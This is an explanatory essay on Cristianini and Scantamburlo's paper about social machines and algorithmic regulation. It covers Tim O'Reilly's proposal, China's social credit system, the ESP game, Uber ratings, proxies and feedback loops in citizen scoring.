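# Cristianini and Scantamburlo on social machines for algorithmic regulation

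## O'Reilly's proposal, China's social credit system and the question the paper asks

Algorithmic regulation is the use of software to govern conduct. A program collects data on what people or firms do, compares the data with a goal, and changes prices, permissions, rewards or penalties to bring conduct closer to that goal. Ride-hailing companies manage their drivers in roughly this way, and lenders have long done something similar with credit scores. Whether governments should do it too is a newer question. The publisher Tim O'Reilly raised it in 2013 and enthusiastically supported the idea.

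In *On social machines for algorithmic regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) asked what would happen if a state acted on that answer. Nello Cristianini is a computer scientist known for his work in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Teresa Scantamburlo works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Both were at the University of Bristol when they wrote the paper. In April 2019 they circulated a preprint, a version shared before journal review. The journal *AI & Society* accepted a revised version in September, published it online on 8 October and printed it in its 2020 volume.

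Cristianini and Scantamburlo are motivated partly by the scale at which web companies operate. These companies already manage more users than most countries have citizens, largely with software, so managing a country that way is no longer fanciful. They use "social regulation" to mean governing a society by encouraging some outcomes over others and steering how a community behaves, and "algorithmic regulation" to mean doing this by algorithmic methods. For most of the paper, they use the latter term more narrowly for digital systems that monitor citizens and try to influence what they do by giving each of them automatic, personalised incentives, such as a discount, a fine or a change in a score. A state that ran such a system would enrol people simply because they are citizens, whereas people choose to open an eBay account.

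Cristianini and Scantamburlo mention in a footnote the legal scholar Karen Yeung's 2017 definition of algorithmic regulation, which is broader than theirs. It covers decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour in some domain by continually computing knowledge from data collected there, and that refine their own operation towards a preset goal. A motorway system that resets speed limits according to traffic could qualify without rewarding or punishing any particular driver, whereas Cristianini and Scantamburlo's definition requires a monitored citizen and an incentive.

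In the published introduction, they also sort the possible consequences into technical, ethical and political ones, which they don't do in the preprint's introduction. They want to separate the risks of a badly built system from the risks of the idea itself. Engineers and courts know more or less how to deal with a scoring system full of errors, but it is much less clear what to think of one that works exactly as its builders intended.

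### What O'Reilly proposed

O'Reilly is the founder of O'Reilly Media, a publisher of computer books, and an investor in technology companies. He set out the idea in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his chapter in the 2013 collection *Beyond Transparency*. His complaint is that governments pile up rules and seldom check whether the rules work. He also uses "regulation" in the engineer's sense as well as the lawyer's. A car's electronics regulate the mixture of fuel and air, an autopilot regulates whatever keeps the aeroplane on course, and a mail provider regulates what reaches the inbox by filtering out spam. O'Reilly finds four things common to them all:

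1. a deep understanding of the outcome that someone wants;
2. measurement, in real time, of whether the system is achieving it;
3. algorithms, by which he means sets of rules, that make adjustments as new data arrive;
4. a deeper review, from time to time, of whether the algorithms themselves are correct and perform as expected.

O'Reilly's best example from government is the central bank. It has a clear target, measures and publishes how the economy is doing against that target, and adjusts the money supply when the economy drifts. Various groups disagree with the US Federal Reserve about when to loosen or tighten, but he observes that most of them accept that somebody has to do this job.

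O'Reilly's proposal keeps law in place. Legislators would write goals, rights and limits into statutes broad enough to last, and agencies would constantly revise the detailed regulations underneath, as programmers revise code. His model is Google, which changes its ranking rules quickly when it discovers a new kind of spam. He contrasts it with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, the commission adopted models that flag hedge funds whose returns look too good compared with those of funds using the same methods, but each flagged case still goes to a long investigation.

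Cristianini and Scantamburlo take up O'Reilly's example of taxis. Cities license taxis to protect passengers and keep enough cars on the road, and O'Reilly thinks licensing does both badly. Uber and Hailo, which match passengers with drivers by smartphone, use location data to bring cars to neighbourhoods that taxis neglect. They also ask passengers and drivers to rate each other. "Drivers who provide poor service are eliminated," O'Reilly writes, and he argues that reputation does more for the customer's experience than any amount of government regulation. He adds that in newer services, where private car owners give one another rides or lend one another their cars, reputation has replaced regulation altogether, "seemingly with no ill effect." The industry was only a few years old when he wrote this, and he offers no data for the claim beyond what users can attest.

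Much of O'Reilly's chapter is about things other than rating people, such as parking meters that charge more at busy times, road tolls that change with traffic, and restaurant inspection results that San Francisco shares with the review site Yelp. One of his simplest cases is about regulating the government's own spending. A government job-search site for veterans cost $5 million a year and, someone told him, had a couple of hundred users. He asked a senior official whether anyone routinely worked out the cost per user of government websites, and nobody did.

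O'Reilly also gives a section to the risks, where he names "mission creep". Once an agency holds data for one purpose, people find other uses for it. For example, American agencies asked for data that the National Security Agency had gathered against foreign terrorism so that they could pursue domestic crimes, including copyright infringement. He proposes collecting the data anyway and strictly limiting its later use. A system that tracks drivers' speed need not keep their locations as long as they stay within the speed limit. He also asks that the data behind decisions be auditable and, where possible, public, and that governments test their systems against the original goal as well as the rules written so far.

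One part of that answer applies poorly to states, because citizens have no competing provider to switch to. O'Reilly concedes that Google keeps many details of its ranking method secret so that spammers cannot exploit them, but he is reassured that people can switch to Bing if the results get worse.

### From rated drivers to scored citizens

Cristianini and Scantamburlo give the central elements of the proposal as clear outcomes, real-time measurements and adjustments of the rules, which are three of the four. They omit the periodic review, and their summary does not mention mission creep or auditable data either. They seem to have merged two lists, since "clear" outcomes appear in the passage on central banks, which has only three items, while "real-time" comes from the longer list.

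The omission matters because the fourth requirement is meant to catch a system that scores well on its own measurements but fails at its purpose, one of the failures that most worry Cristianini and Scantamburlo. A defender of O'Reilly would cite this requirement first. A fair test of his proposal has to include it, even though it would not settle the dispute, since O'Reilly leaves the review to the governments that run the systems and relies on open data to let outsiders check them.

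The paper also turns O'Reilly's remark about reputation outdoing regulation, which concerned customer experience in hired cars, into a general conclusion about social governance: data and a reputation system can do better than any amount of government regulation. O'Reilly partly invited this reading by telling governments to study ride-sharing services and adopt their methods wherever no ill effects show up. Still, his chapter discusses ratings of drivers, passengers, restaurants and lodgings, and never proposes a score for every citizen.

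The closest O'Reilly comes to a citizen score is a future in which cameras and GPS ticket every speeding motorist automatically. He remarks that most people would find this intrusive and alarming, then turns to a more attractive idea, speed limits that adapt to weather and traffic. Even the automatic ticket differs from a citizen score, because it penalizes one act and the matter ends once the motorist pays. A score combines many kinds of acts and affects the person's next transaction, perhaps with a landlord or an employer who doesn't care about speeding. Cristianini and Scantamburlo go further than O'Reilly when they write that the key idea "can take the form of" a system that scores citizens. This is reasonable to explore, given how many of the parts exist, but their conclusions are about their extension of O'Reilly's proposal, and only some of them apply to smart parking meters.

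### Politics without politics

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, made the best-known attack on O'Reilly's idea in a 2014 essay for *The Guardian*, before the paper was published. He charged that algorithmic regulation promises politics without politics. In his view, its admirers treat disagreement as a shortage of data, when people often disagree because their interests conflict or because they want different kinds of society.

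Morozov returned to the subject in *The New Yorker* that October, in a passage reproduced on the P2P Foundation's wiki page *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*. He describes O'Reilly's aim as replacing rigid rules with fluid, personalised feedback loops, and asks, somewhat sarcastically, why anyone should ban taxi drivers from dumping sandwich wrappers on the back seat if a one-star rating will punish them faster. He traces the principle to Stafford Beer, a British practitioner of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. Beer designed a data network for managing the economy of socialist Chile in the early 1970s, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo also draw on his work. Morozov argues that the same technique can serve very different politics, so it is odd to present it as a way out of politics.

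Tim McCormick, a reader of the chapter, raised this difficulty with O'Reilly on Twitter in February 2014, asking whether "wicked problems" escape the first requirement because people bring conflicting values to them. The term comes from a 1973 essay on planning and refers to public problems on which people cannot even agree what would count as a solution.

O'Reilly partly answers this. Politics would take place when legislators choose the outcomes, and the central bank shows that people can accept a regulator whose individual decisions they dislike. But inflation is measured as a number, while O'Reilly's own list of outcomes is safety, health, fairness and opportunity, and two people who both want fairness may want opposite things from the tax office. Scoring citizens makes this problem worse, because a score has to put different kinds of duties on a single scale. Somebody must decide how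 many points an unpaid loan is worth compared with a conviction for drunk driving, as officials in at least one Chinese county did.

### China's system as the paper describes it

Cristianini and Scantamburlo take their facts about China mainly from a 2018 study by Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and governance. The Social Credit System began as a sort of Chinese counterpart to the FICO score, which American lenders use to judge borrowers, and then spread into a campaign for honest conduct in general. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build the system by 2020. The plan called for a legal framework, credit investigation and oversight, a market in credit services, and a scheme of incentives and punishments, but it did not mention scores.

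At the national level, the main working part in 2019 was the Joint Punishment System. Authorities put a person or firm on a blacklist for "trust-breaking acts" or on a red list for good conduct, with no category in between. The acts range from tax evasion, fake goods and false advertising to refusing military service and gathering a mob to disturb social order. The penalties reach well beyond the original offence. Blacklisted people could lose access to high-speed trains, flights and star-rated hotels, could not hold senior posts in state-owned companies, and could not send their children to fee-paying schools.

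The use of points in China's social credit system came from local experiments. In Suining county, every citizen started with 1,000 points. They lost 50 for a drunk-driving conviction, 30 to 50 for failing to repay a loan, and 35 for having a child without family-planning permission. Citizens could recover lost points after two to five years. The county used each person's total to place them in a class from A to D. Those in class A had preferential access to jobs, while those in lower classes faced closer scrutiny when they sought a loan, Party membership, a place in the army or basic welfare. State media criticised the scheme, and the county dropped the classes. The city of Rongcheng ran a similar scheme of scores and ranks, and the central government named it a demonstration city.

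Cristianini and Scantamburlo are not quite consistent about China's social credit system. They first call it "a national scoring system for its citizens" and a paradigmatic example, but later explain, correctly, that the national plans contain no score. Another finding by Creemers, which they report in a footnote, weakens the example. Apart from credit scoring, he saw little evidence that the system used algorithmic analysis at all. A person's standing depended on the record of their own conduct, and the technology mostly made many records easier to handle. A blacklist of that kind attaches heavy penalties to a file, but it does not obviously measure anything in real time or adjust its own rules, so it is doubtful that it could count as an autonomous system in Cristianini and Scantamburlo's sense.

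Cristianini and Scantamburlo may have had some of these reservations themselves. In the preprint they called China's scheme probably "the most ambitious project" of its type, but in the journal version they call it only an example of such a project. They also concede there that the systems states are building do not match those of the private sector, despite O'Reilly's recommendation.

The evidence for their claim that the building blocks are already in place comes from several countries and companies, each of which had some of them. China had broad penalties but little automation. Estonia gave every citizen a digital identity linked to public and private databases, but had no score. Singapore was moving towards services that anticipate what residents need. Uber had measurements, scores and automatic incentives, but only for its drivers and riders. Nobody had combined all the blocks for a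 whole society, and the paper is about what would follow if somebody did.

### The system since 2019

The 2020 deadline passed without a general law. The government published a draft Social Credit Law for comment in November 2022, but *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page on NPC Observer, a site that tracks China's national legislature, still listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. The law was also not among the ten bills before the legislature's standing committee that August, according to People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026).

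The system has developed through policy documents and administrative rules rather than a general statute. In March 2025 the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued Opinions on improving it, which cover public bodies, companies, social organisations and individuals. New rules took effect in April 2026 on credit repair, the procedure by which someone with a bad record corrects the lapse and gets the entry cleared. Credit repair is important if the system is seen as a feedback loop, because a permanent penalty gives its target no reason to improve.

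Chinese authorities grade firms more than citizens. The government's 2026 plan for credit evaluation concerns enterprises, and the tax authorities also run their own grading. In June, China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026) cited a State Taxation Administration report that the number of creditworthy businesses was rising and that more companies were repairing their records. This looks like the response that Cristianini and Scantamburlo expect from anyone who is scored. However, the claim comes from the body that awards the grades, and better grades could reflect either more honest taxpaying or more attention to the grade.

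There is still no single national score for individuals. A person may be on a blacklist, typically after defying a court judgment or breaking a particular regulation, and may also have points in a city's scheme or a commercial score from a company such as Alibaba's affiliate Sesame Credit. Popular accounts of China often treat these separate systems as one.

China's system may become more automated. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), a news agency report from November, describes a study by a Chinese legal scholar who expects artificial intelligence to greatly strengthen the government's ability to monitor and assess citizens, and risk creating large-scale surveillance. If that happens as officials integrate the technology, the system would be closer to the one Cristianini and Scantamburlo imagined in 2019 than the one Creemers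 had described to them.

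## What a social machine is and when it counts as an autonomous agent

Cristianini and Scantamburlo define a machine as a system of parts, each with a definite function, that interact in a specific way to perform a task. In a social machine, some of the parts are people, whom they call participants, and the whole does something no single part could easily do alone. The term is neutral and covers post offices, auctions, elections, car factories and Wikipedia. Their more controversial claim is that some social machines pursue goals of their own. Whether that is true depends on what "autonomous" and "goal" mean.

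### From the web's inventor to unwitting participants

Smart and Shadbolt, in *Social Machines*, trace the use of the term "social machine" on the web to *Weaving the Web*, a 1999 book by Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, and Mark Fischetti. Berners-Lee and Fischetti imagined people doing the creative work online while computers handled the administration. Berners-Lee was hopeful about such arrangements, and in Scientific American's *The Web Turns 20* he asks whether people can design social machines to do better science or improve democracy.

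Smart and Shadbolt find this division of labour too rigid, partly because people often create things with the help of machines. They require only that people and technology make complementary contributions to a joint process. But they observe that researchers seem to expect active participation, and that a site whose visitors only browse doesn't seem to count as a social machine.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo drop that expectation. Somebody who only watches YouTube is a participant in their sense, because their viewing record gives the software information about the videos. Participants need not be willing or even aware that they are participating. Without this change, the concept would fit a citizen score poorly, since many citizens would contribute to one just by going about their lives.

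The change also makes it harder to say who is not a participant. In *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (2021), a follow-up written with the philosopher James Ladyman, Cristianini and Scantamburlo give part of an answer. Participants interact through a standardised interface, which can restrict their options and how they communicate. Ballot papers and apps do this, but a street camera does not, so a passer-by whom it films is presumably just a source of data, at least until the recording affects what that person can do next.

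### Instructions and incentives

A designer can get work out of participants in two ways. The top-down way is to tell them what to do and reward them for doing it. Workers on an assembly line repeat fixed operations, and it doesn't matter who performs them as long as the timing and the result stay the same. Clerks in a bureaucracy follow rules and fill in standard forms. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, people tag photographs or type out handwritten words for customers whose overall aim they may never learn. Cristianini and Scantamburlo suggest that a social machine of this kind might use a "social compiler", which would break a big job into elementary operations and assign each one to a person or a computer, much as an ordinary compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor.

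The bottom-up approach lets participants pursue their own ends under rules that make their combined choices produce an outcome the designer wants. Finding such rules is the aim of mechanism design, a branch of game theory. Mechanism designers start from the desired outcome and look for rules under which self-interested players will produce it, whereas game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out how such players will behave.

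An eBay auction is an example. The seller wants to find the buyer who will pay the most, but buyers would rather not reveal their maximum. eBay asks each buyer for a maximum and bids for them only as high as it needs to, so the winner pays roughly the second-highest maximum. Suppose a camera is worth £100 to one bidder and £80 to her only rival. Whether she enters £100 or £90, she wins and pays a little over £80. If she enters £70, she loses a camera she would happily have bought for £80. She gains nothing by understating her maximum, so she may as well enter the true one.

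In 2019 Cristianini and Scantamburlo called mechanism design "perfectly suited" to O'Reilly's demand for clear outcomes, because it fixes the goal before the rules. But two years later Cristianini and colleagues wrote that no general method exists for turning a desired collective behaviour into incentives for individuals, and that auctions are among the few cases anyone has solved. This is a serious difficulty for a government that wants to regulate a society this way, because a goal such as "fairness" isn't yet precise enough to design for. An auction is simpler because the auctioneer has one item to sell and needs to discover one number.

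### The ESP game

Cristianini and Scantamburlo's clearest example of a machine whose goal differs from its participants' goals is a guessing game. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) described the game as a way to get people to label pictures for fun. Search engines needed the labels because computers could not yet reliably tell what a picture showed.

The game's server randomly pairs two strangers who cannot communicate and shows them the same image. Each types guesses at what the other is typing, and as soon as both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next image. They have two and a half minutes to get through fifteen images and get a large bonus if they agree on all of them. The server keeps the agreed word as a label and makes it taboo for later pairs who see the same image, so they have to agree on a different one. When pairs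 keep skipping an image, the server retires it.

Nobody asks the players to describe the image, but it is all they have in common, so a word about it is the easiest one to agree on. The resulting labels were good. Fifteen people who had not played looked at six labels for each of twenty images, and on average they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it.

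Cristianini and Scantamburlo's claim that 5,000 people can label more than 400 million images this way in a month is based on a projection, although the 2021 paper credits it to experiments. Von Ahn and Dabbish measured that a pair produced 3.89 labels a minute and extrapolated from that rate. Playing around the clock, 5,000 people in 2,500 pairs would produce about 14 million labels a day, enough to attach one word to each of the 425 million images then in Google's index in 31 days. If each person played for an hour a day, finishing in the same time would take 120,000 people.

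Over four months in 2003, von Ahn and Dabbish observed 13,630 players produce 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that by July 2008 at least 200,000 people had played and the total had passed 50 million labels. At the projected rate, players would have produced that many in about four days. The actual output was lower, but it still shows that people will do useful work as a by-product of playing.

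A more interesting problem with the example is that the game rewards agreement rather than description. A pair gets the same points for any match, so a player's best move is to type the word the partner is most likely to type, which may not be the most informative one. Jain and Parkes prove a version of this in a mathematical model where each player first decides how hard to think and then in what order to type the words. Low effort brings to mind only common words, while high effort draws on everything relevant to the image. If players only want to match quickly, thinking little and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If rare words instead earn enough more points than common ones, there is an equilibrium in which both players think hard and type the rarest words first.

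Actual play looks more like the lazy equilibrium. Jain and Parkes cite a study of Google's version of the game by Weber and colleagues, who found that 81% of the images labeled "guy" were also labeled "man". They also wrote a bot that guessed labels from the taboo words alone. On images with at least one taboo word, it matched the human player 81% of the time. Google had already tried giving more points for more descriptive labels, but Weber and colleagues thought the difference in points was too small to change much.

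### When a social machine is an agent

In their 2019 paper, Cristianini and Scantamburlo call a system autonomous when it acts under its own control. They call it goal-driven when it pursues goals specified by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent can be described as seeking higher numbers. An autonomous social machine, or ASM, is a social machine whose overall behaviour its participants cannot determine. It can also be goal-driven if its behaviour has the net effect of increasing some quantity. They treat talk of an agent's beliefs and preferences as a convenience, so using such terms for YouTube does not imply that it has a mind.

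The condition about participants is too broad on its own. Assembly workers don't control the line either, yet Cristianini and Scantamburlo say that a typical assembly line is not autonomous, because it cannot react to changes around it without new instructions from outside. They therefore rely on a second condition that their definition of an ASM doesn't spell out.

The 2021 paper defines an agent as any system that can choose among actions that affect its environment. An agent is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine the choice, in a way that depends on its present and past interactions with the environment. If something outside the agent makes the choice, the agent is "heteronomous". An autonomous agent is goal-driven if, on average, its choices do better than random ones at achieving some outcome. They need not be the best possible choices, and someone else may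 have set the goal. Cristianini and colleagues give the example of eels migrating to the Sargasso Sea, which all end up in the same place even though each responds to its own situation on the way.

Mechanical Turk usually fails this test, because customers outside the system decide which tasks it performs. Cristianini has kept using the idea of social machines. *The Shortcut*, his 2023 book for general readers, has a chapter on them, though *Machina Sapiens* (2024) is mostly about language models.

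### Assembly lines, Wikipedia, YouTube and China's blacklists

The assembly line also fails the stricter test if the system is only the conveyor and its workers. The whole car company does respond when sales fall, but it includes managers who can determine its behaviour, so it fails the original condition instead.

Wikipedia is harder to classify. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call it "a kind of hybrid case" because its editors continually debate and revise the rules that govern them. It seems to be a full agent by the 2021 definition, since it makes its decisions internally and is much better than random at producing an encyclopedia. But the condition that "participants cannot determine the behaviour of the whole" can be read in two ways. It could mean that no individual participant has control, which is true of Wikipedia but would also make a national election an autonomous machine. Or it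 could mean that the participants lack control even collectively, which is not true of Wikipedia's editors and would also rule out as an ASM a citizen score whose formula the citizens could vote to change. Cristianini and Scantamburlo mostly write as if the first reading were enough, but their worries about a scored society make more sense under the second.

YouTube's recommender is their best example. It learns from its viewers' choices and can handle videos that did not exist when engineers built it. Viewers want something to watch, but the system maximises time spent on the site or advertising revenue, and no viewer can change that goal. The recommender is autonomous in the sense that nobody picks its individual recommendations, though Google can still change what it maximises or turn it off.

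China's blacklists are social machines, with officials, courts and databases as parts. Cristianini and Scantamburlo say they are not autonomous, because the authorities make a binary decision instead of computing a score and because no algorithm generates the incentives. The first reason is weak, since a thermostat's decision is also binary and they count thermostats as goal-driven agents. Adding a score would not be enough to make the blacklists autonomous. Suining county had a score, but officials fixed the number of points for each offence in advance, so the points did not adapt.

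The second reason is much better. Officials and courts put people on the lists under rules that come from above, and even if a computer blocks the sale of a train ticket, it is applying a penalty that somebody else chose. In the terms of the 2021 paper, the blacklists are heteronomous. Counting the central government as part of the system doesn't make it qualify, because the larger system can revise its own rules but, like the car company, contains people who determine what it does. So the conclusion that China's system does not qualify seems right wherever one draws the boundary. YouTube is less clear-cut, because the recommender and its users qualify only if one leaves out Google's managers.

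### Beer's dictum

Cristianini and Scantamburlo draw on Stafford Beer, the cyberneticist who worked on Chile's data network, to define a system's goal. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address at the University of Valladolid, Beer (2002) said, "The purpose of a system is what it does." They conclude that distinguishing intended from unintended consequences is pointless in a control system. The goal of an ASM is whatever its choices reveal, regardless of what its designer intended.

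Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, without reference to this paper. He argues that if the slogan is true, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system is to emit carbon dioxide. Both claims are obviously false, because the hospital is trying to cure everyone and often fails, and the emissions are a side effect. This objection threatens Cristianini and Scantamburlo's argument. If every effect is a purpose, then everything that has effects has goals, and it would be unremarkable for a scoring system to have goals its participants never chose.

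One reply is that Beer was talking about how an observer should describe a system. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Such a description doesn't need to match anybody's intentions, but it should help to predict what the system will do next. Alexander accepts prediction as the test. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, named after the slogan's initials, he points out that a hospital would welcome a cheap way to raise its cure rate and would fire anyone who proposed lowering the rate back to 66%. An observer could predict both reactions by assuming that the hospital's purpose is to cure as many patients as possible, but not by assuming that it is to cure two-thirds of them. Alexander does accept talk of purpose for an undesigned system with no humans in it. An ASM is an awkward case for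 him because it has designers and many human participants, yet none of them chooses its actions.

The hospital example counts against Beer's wording but if anything supports his method, since an observer could learn all this by watching how the hospital reacts to proposals. Jared Peterson, one of Alexander's commenters, suggests looking for a system that adapts and continues towards the same result even when people push against it. The buses pass this test for transport, because they take another route if the city closes a road. They fail it for carbon dioxide, because emissions fall if the city buys electric buses, and nothing in the system works to bring them back up.

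This test is stricter than requiring a system to do better than random. A recommender that keeps people watching will also do better than random at keeping them up late, but that doesn't make lost sleep its goal. If people became able to watch as much as before and still get to bed on time, lost sleep would be a goal only if the recommender then found another way to keep them awake.

The test also counts against one of Cristianini and Scantamburlo's own examples. They say that if credit scoring was introduced to speed up banks' decisions but ended up changing how consumers behave, then regulating consumers is the purpose of credit scoring. But suppose borrowers stopped caring about their scores, and the scores still predicted who would repay. Lenders would have little reason to change the formula, so the effect on consumers looks more like the carbon dioxide than the bus route. A state system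 that raised its penalties whenever citizens failed to improve would be different, because it would be pursuing a change in their conduct.

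## How a score steers behaviour and how the feedback loop can fail

A system that raises its penalties whenever people fail to improve works on the same principle as a thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a chosen temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers call the thermostat the controller, the room the controlled system and the chosen temperature the set-point. The loop is "closed" because the controller's next action depends on how far the room still is from the set-point. If the set-point is 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the heating runs until the room reaches 20. If someone then opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes back on, so the loop can correct for disturbances nobody planned for.

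Cristianini and Scantamburlo apply the thermostat analogy to people instead of a room. Customers' ratings, phone sensors and payment records serve as the thermometer, a score shows how well each person's conduct matches the target, and rewards and penalties serve as the heating. The controller needs the clear target and measurements that O'Reilly asked for, as well as some ability to predict the effects of its actions.

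People's responses are much harder to predict than a radiator's. A radiator warms the room directly, but a lower score changes a person's behaviour only if they notice it, care about it and know what to do differently. The proposal therefore assumes that citizens act rationally and adapt to get the most benefit. A driver whose rating falls for no stated reason may want to improve but change the wrong thing.

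Many incentives work without a closed loop. A cigarette tax discourages smoking, but every smoker pays the same amount per packet, regardless of their progress in cutting down. The Dutch city of Enschede came closer to a closed loop when it invested €36 million in an app that profiles how each user travels and rewards cycling and walking.

### Guessing tastes and enforcing standards

A recommender system uses ratings to predict what someone will like. If two people have agreed about twenty films, it suggests to one of them another film the other enjoyed. A reputation system combines people's ratings of one another into a score that others use to decide whom to trust, and it judges everyone by the same standard. Cristianini and Scantamburlo take this distinction from Audun Jøsang and colleagues, who call the second use "collaborative sanctioning". They also point out that recommenders of this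 type assume honest raters, while reputation systems must be designed to handle some cheating.

The difference between a recommender and a reputation system matters most when raters disagree. Suppose half of a talkative driver's passengers like to chat and the other half want silence. A recommender could use the disagreement to match the driver with passengers who like to chat. A reputation system averages the ratings, so the driver loses stars for being matched with the wrong passengers, which isn't the driver's fault.

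### Credit scores, eBay and Uber

The American company FICO introduced its general-purpose credit score in 1989. Payment history makes up 35% of the score, amounts owed 30% and the length of a person's credit history 15%. A low score can mean a higher interest rate or no loan at all, and landlords and employers may ask for the credit report behind it. Borrowers therefore have good reason to pay on time and stay well below their credit limits. They can't do much about the length of their history except wait, so that part of the score hardly affects their behaviour, though it may help lenders predict repayment.

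The behaviour a score encourages depends on the data used to calculate it. Some newer credit scores, such as Sesame Credit's, also use data on shopping and social networks. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite the columnist John Gapper, who argued that these scores reward people for buying through the platform and having highly rated friends, whereas a traditional score rewards them for borrowing less.

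On eBay the reward comes from other users. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that top-rated sellers could get about 3% more for the same item. Buyers pay this bonus when they choose a seller they trust, so eBay doesn't have to pay it or decide who deserves it.

Uber is the paper's main example of a score with a penalty attached. Drivers on some of its services risked "deactivation", the loss of their account, if their average rating fell below 4.6 stars out of five. The World Economic Forum's *Uber will start deactivating riders with low ratings* (2019) gave the same figure but quoted an Uber executive saying that the minimum could vary between cities. Slides by Uber (2023) put it at 4.5 for Minneapolis–St Paul.

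According to Uber's *How star ratings work*, a driver's rating is now the average of their last 500 ratings. If all the other ratings are fives, a single one-star rating lowers the average to 4.8 for a driver with 20 ratings, but only to 4.99 for a driver with 500. If the minimum is 4.5, a driver who otherwise gets only fives would need 63 one-star ratings in the last 500 to fall below it. But a driver who gets four stars from everyone is far below the minimum, although many of those passengers presumably meant four stars as praise. Since 2017, Uber has excluded low ratings caused by things drivers can't control, such as traffic.

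Drivers can still lose work because of low ratings. Uber has published an app screen that shows a driver losing access to rides for this reason, with a button to appeal. Drivers can also lose one kind of work while keeping another. But Uber lists expired documents and failed identity checks among the most common reasons for losing access, and Uber (2026) names expired documents and background checks in its Colorado policy. In Italy, Uber promises that a human will always review the case, so the loop there isn't fully automatic.

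Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports a survey of New York drivers who had lost their accounts. Of the Uber drivers, 74% had a rating of at least 4.8 at the time, and 37% said the company had removed them over alleged customer complaints. The survey can't show how often Uber removes drivers in general, but together with Uber's own lists it suggests that the star average directly causes only a minority of removals. The average may still steer drivers, who may have high ratings partly because they fear falling below the minimum. If that threat works well, Uber will seldom have to carry it out.

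### Reactivity and proxies

People often behave differently when somebody measures them, an effect sociologists call reactivity. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied law school rankings, wrote that such measures "elicit responses from people who intervene in the objects they measure". Schools changed how they selected students, spent money and organised work to rise in the rankings. Some hired "ranking managers" and manipulated internal rules. The rankings had begun as a way to make institutions more accountable to the public, but became a goal in themselves.

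A social score is meant to produce reactivity, since it couldn't regulate anything if nobody reacted to it. But people react to what the system measures, which is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody cares about. They can raise the proxy without achieving the goal, just as holding a lighter under a thermostat's sensor raises the reading but leaves the room cold.

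Passengers' ratings are a proxy for good service. Uber's *Understand and improve your driver rating* advises drivers to keep the car clean, dress neatly, be polite and offer extras such as water, snacks and phone chargers. Passengers may well appreciate all this, but few can tell whether the brakes are worn. The researcher Alex Rosenblat reported that some drivers put up with bad behaviour from passengers because they feared a retaliatory review. These drivers' ratings stay high partly because they have stopped enforcing their own standards for how passengers behave.

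Cristianini and Scantamburlo worry particularly about proxies that get worse over time. Their example is academic publishing. The number of papers an academic wrote may have been a fair sign of productivity before anyone rewarded it. But once careers depended on that number, many academics put quantity ahead of quality, and journals multiplied to print the results. A social score could similarly push citizens towards conduct that does them no good, because anyone who refused would fall behind.

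O'Reilly's periodic review could catch this only if the reviewers had evidence about the goal besides the system's own scores, ideally a measure that nobody has had a reason to game. The system's scores will show improvement even if the goal is not being met.

### Rewards that depend on other people

If every thermostat on a street is set to keep its house one degree above the street's average temperature, each house heats up, which raises the average and therefore every set-point. The street never reaches its target, and the temperature stops rising only when the boilers reach full power.

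A score can have the same flaw if it rewards the top 10% of people, or compares each person with the community's average. However much everybody improves, only a tenth can be in the top tenth. Each person might prefer that everybody ease off, but the first to do so loses the bonus. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call the result a drifting value function, meaning that the conduct the system rewards keeps shifting even though nobody has decided to change it.

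Uber's rule for passengers has this problem to a small degree. The World Economic Forum reported that in 2019 the company began removing riders in the United States and Canada whose ratings were significantly below their city's average. If other riders become more polite, a rider who behaves as before looks worse by comparison. This is probably harmless, since most people can be polite without exhausting themselves, but a competition over unpaid overtime could be harmful. A fixed standard, such as paying one's taxes on time, avoids the problem because everyone can meet it.

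### Merged scores and growing gaps

Separate scores limit how far a mistake or a misfortune can spread. If someone loses a job and misses a loan payment, and only lenders see the credit score, borrowing gets more expensive. If employers use the score too, the missed payment also makes it harder to find a new job and repay the loan. Cristianini and Scantamburlo therefore suggest that several scores and loops might be safer and more stable than a single national one. Suining county's points total was a local example of a single combined score.

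The spiral of debt and unemployment is an example of positive feedback, which amplifies a difference instead of correcting it as a thermostat does. Basing people's scores partly on their friends' scores could also cause positive feedback. If knowing a low scorer lowers a person's own score, people will avoid low scorers, who then have fewer chances to recover.

In a made-up example, two people have scores of 51 and 49, and the average is 50. Each round, the system moves each score away from the average by 20% of its current distance, because a high score brings opportunities that raise it further and a low score takes opportunities away. After one round, the scores are 51.2 and 48.8. The gap is multiplied by 1.2 each round, so after *n* rounds it is 2 × 1.2ⁿ.

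| Rounds | Higher score | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 56.2 | 43.8 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 65.4 | 34.6 | 30.8 |
| 20 | 88.3 | 11.7 | 76.7 |

The two people may have behaved equally well after the start, but an observer who saw only their final scores would probably conclude that they were very different people.

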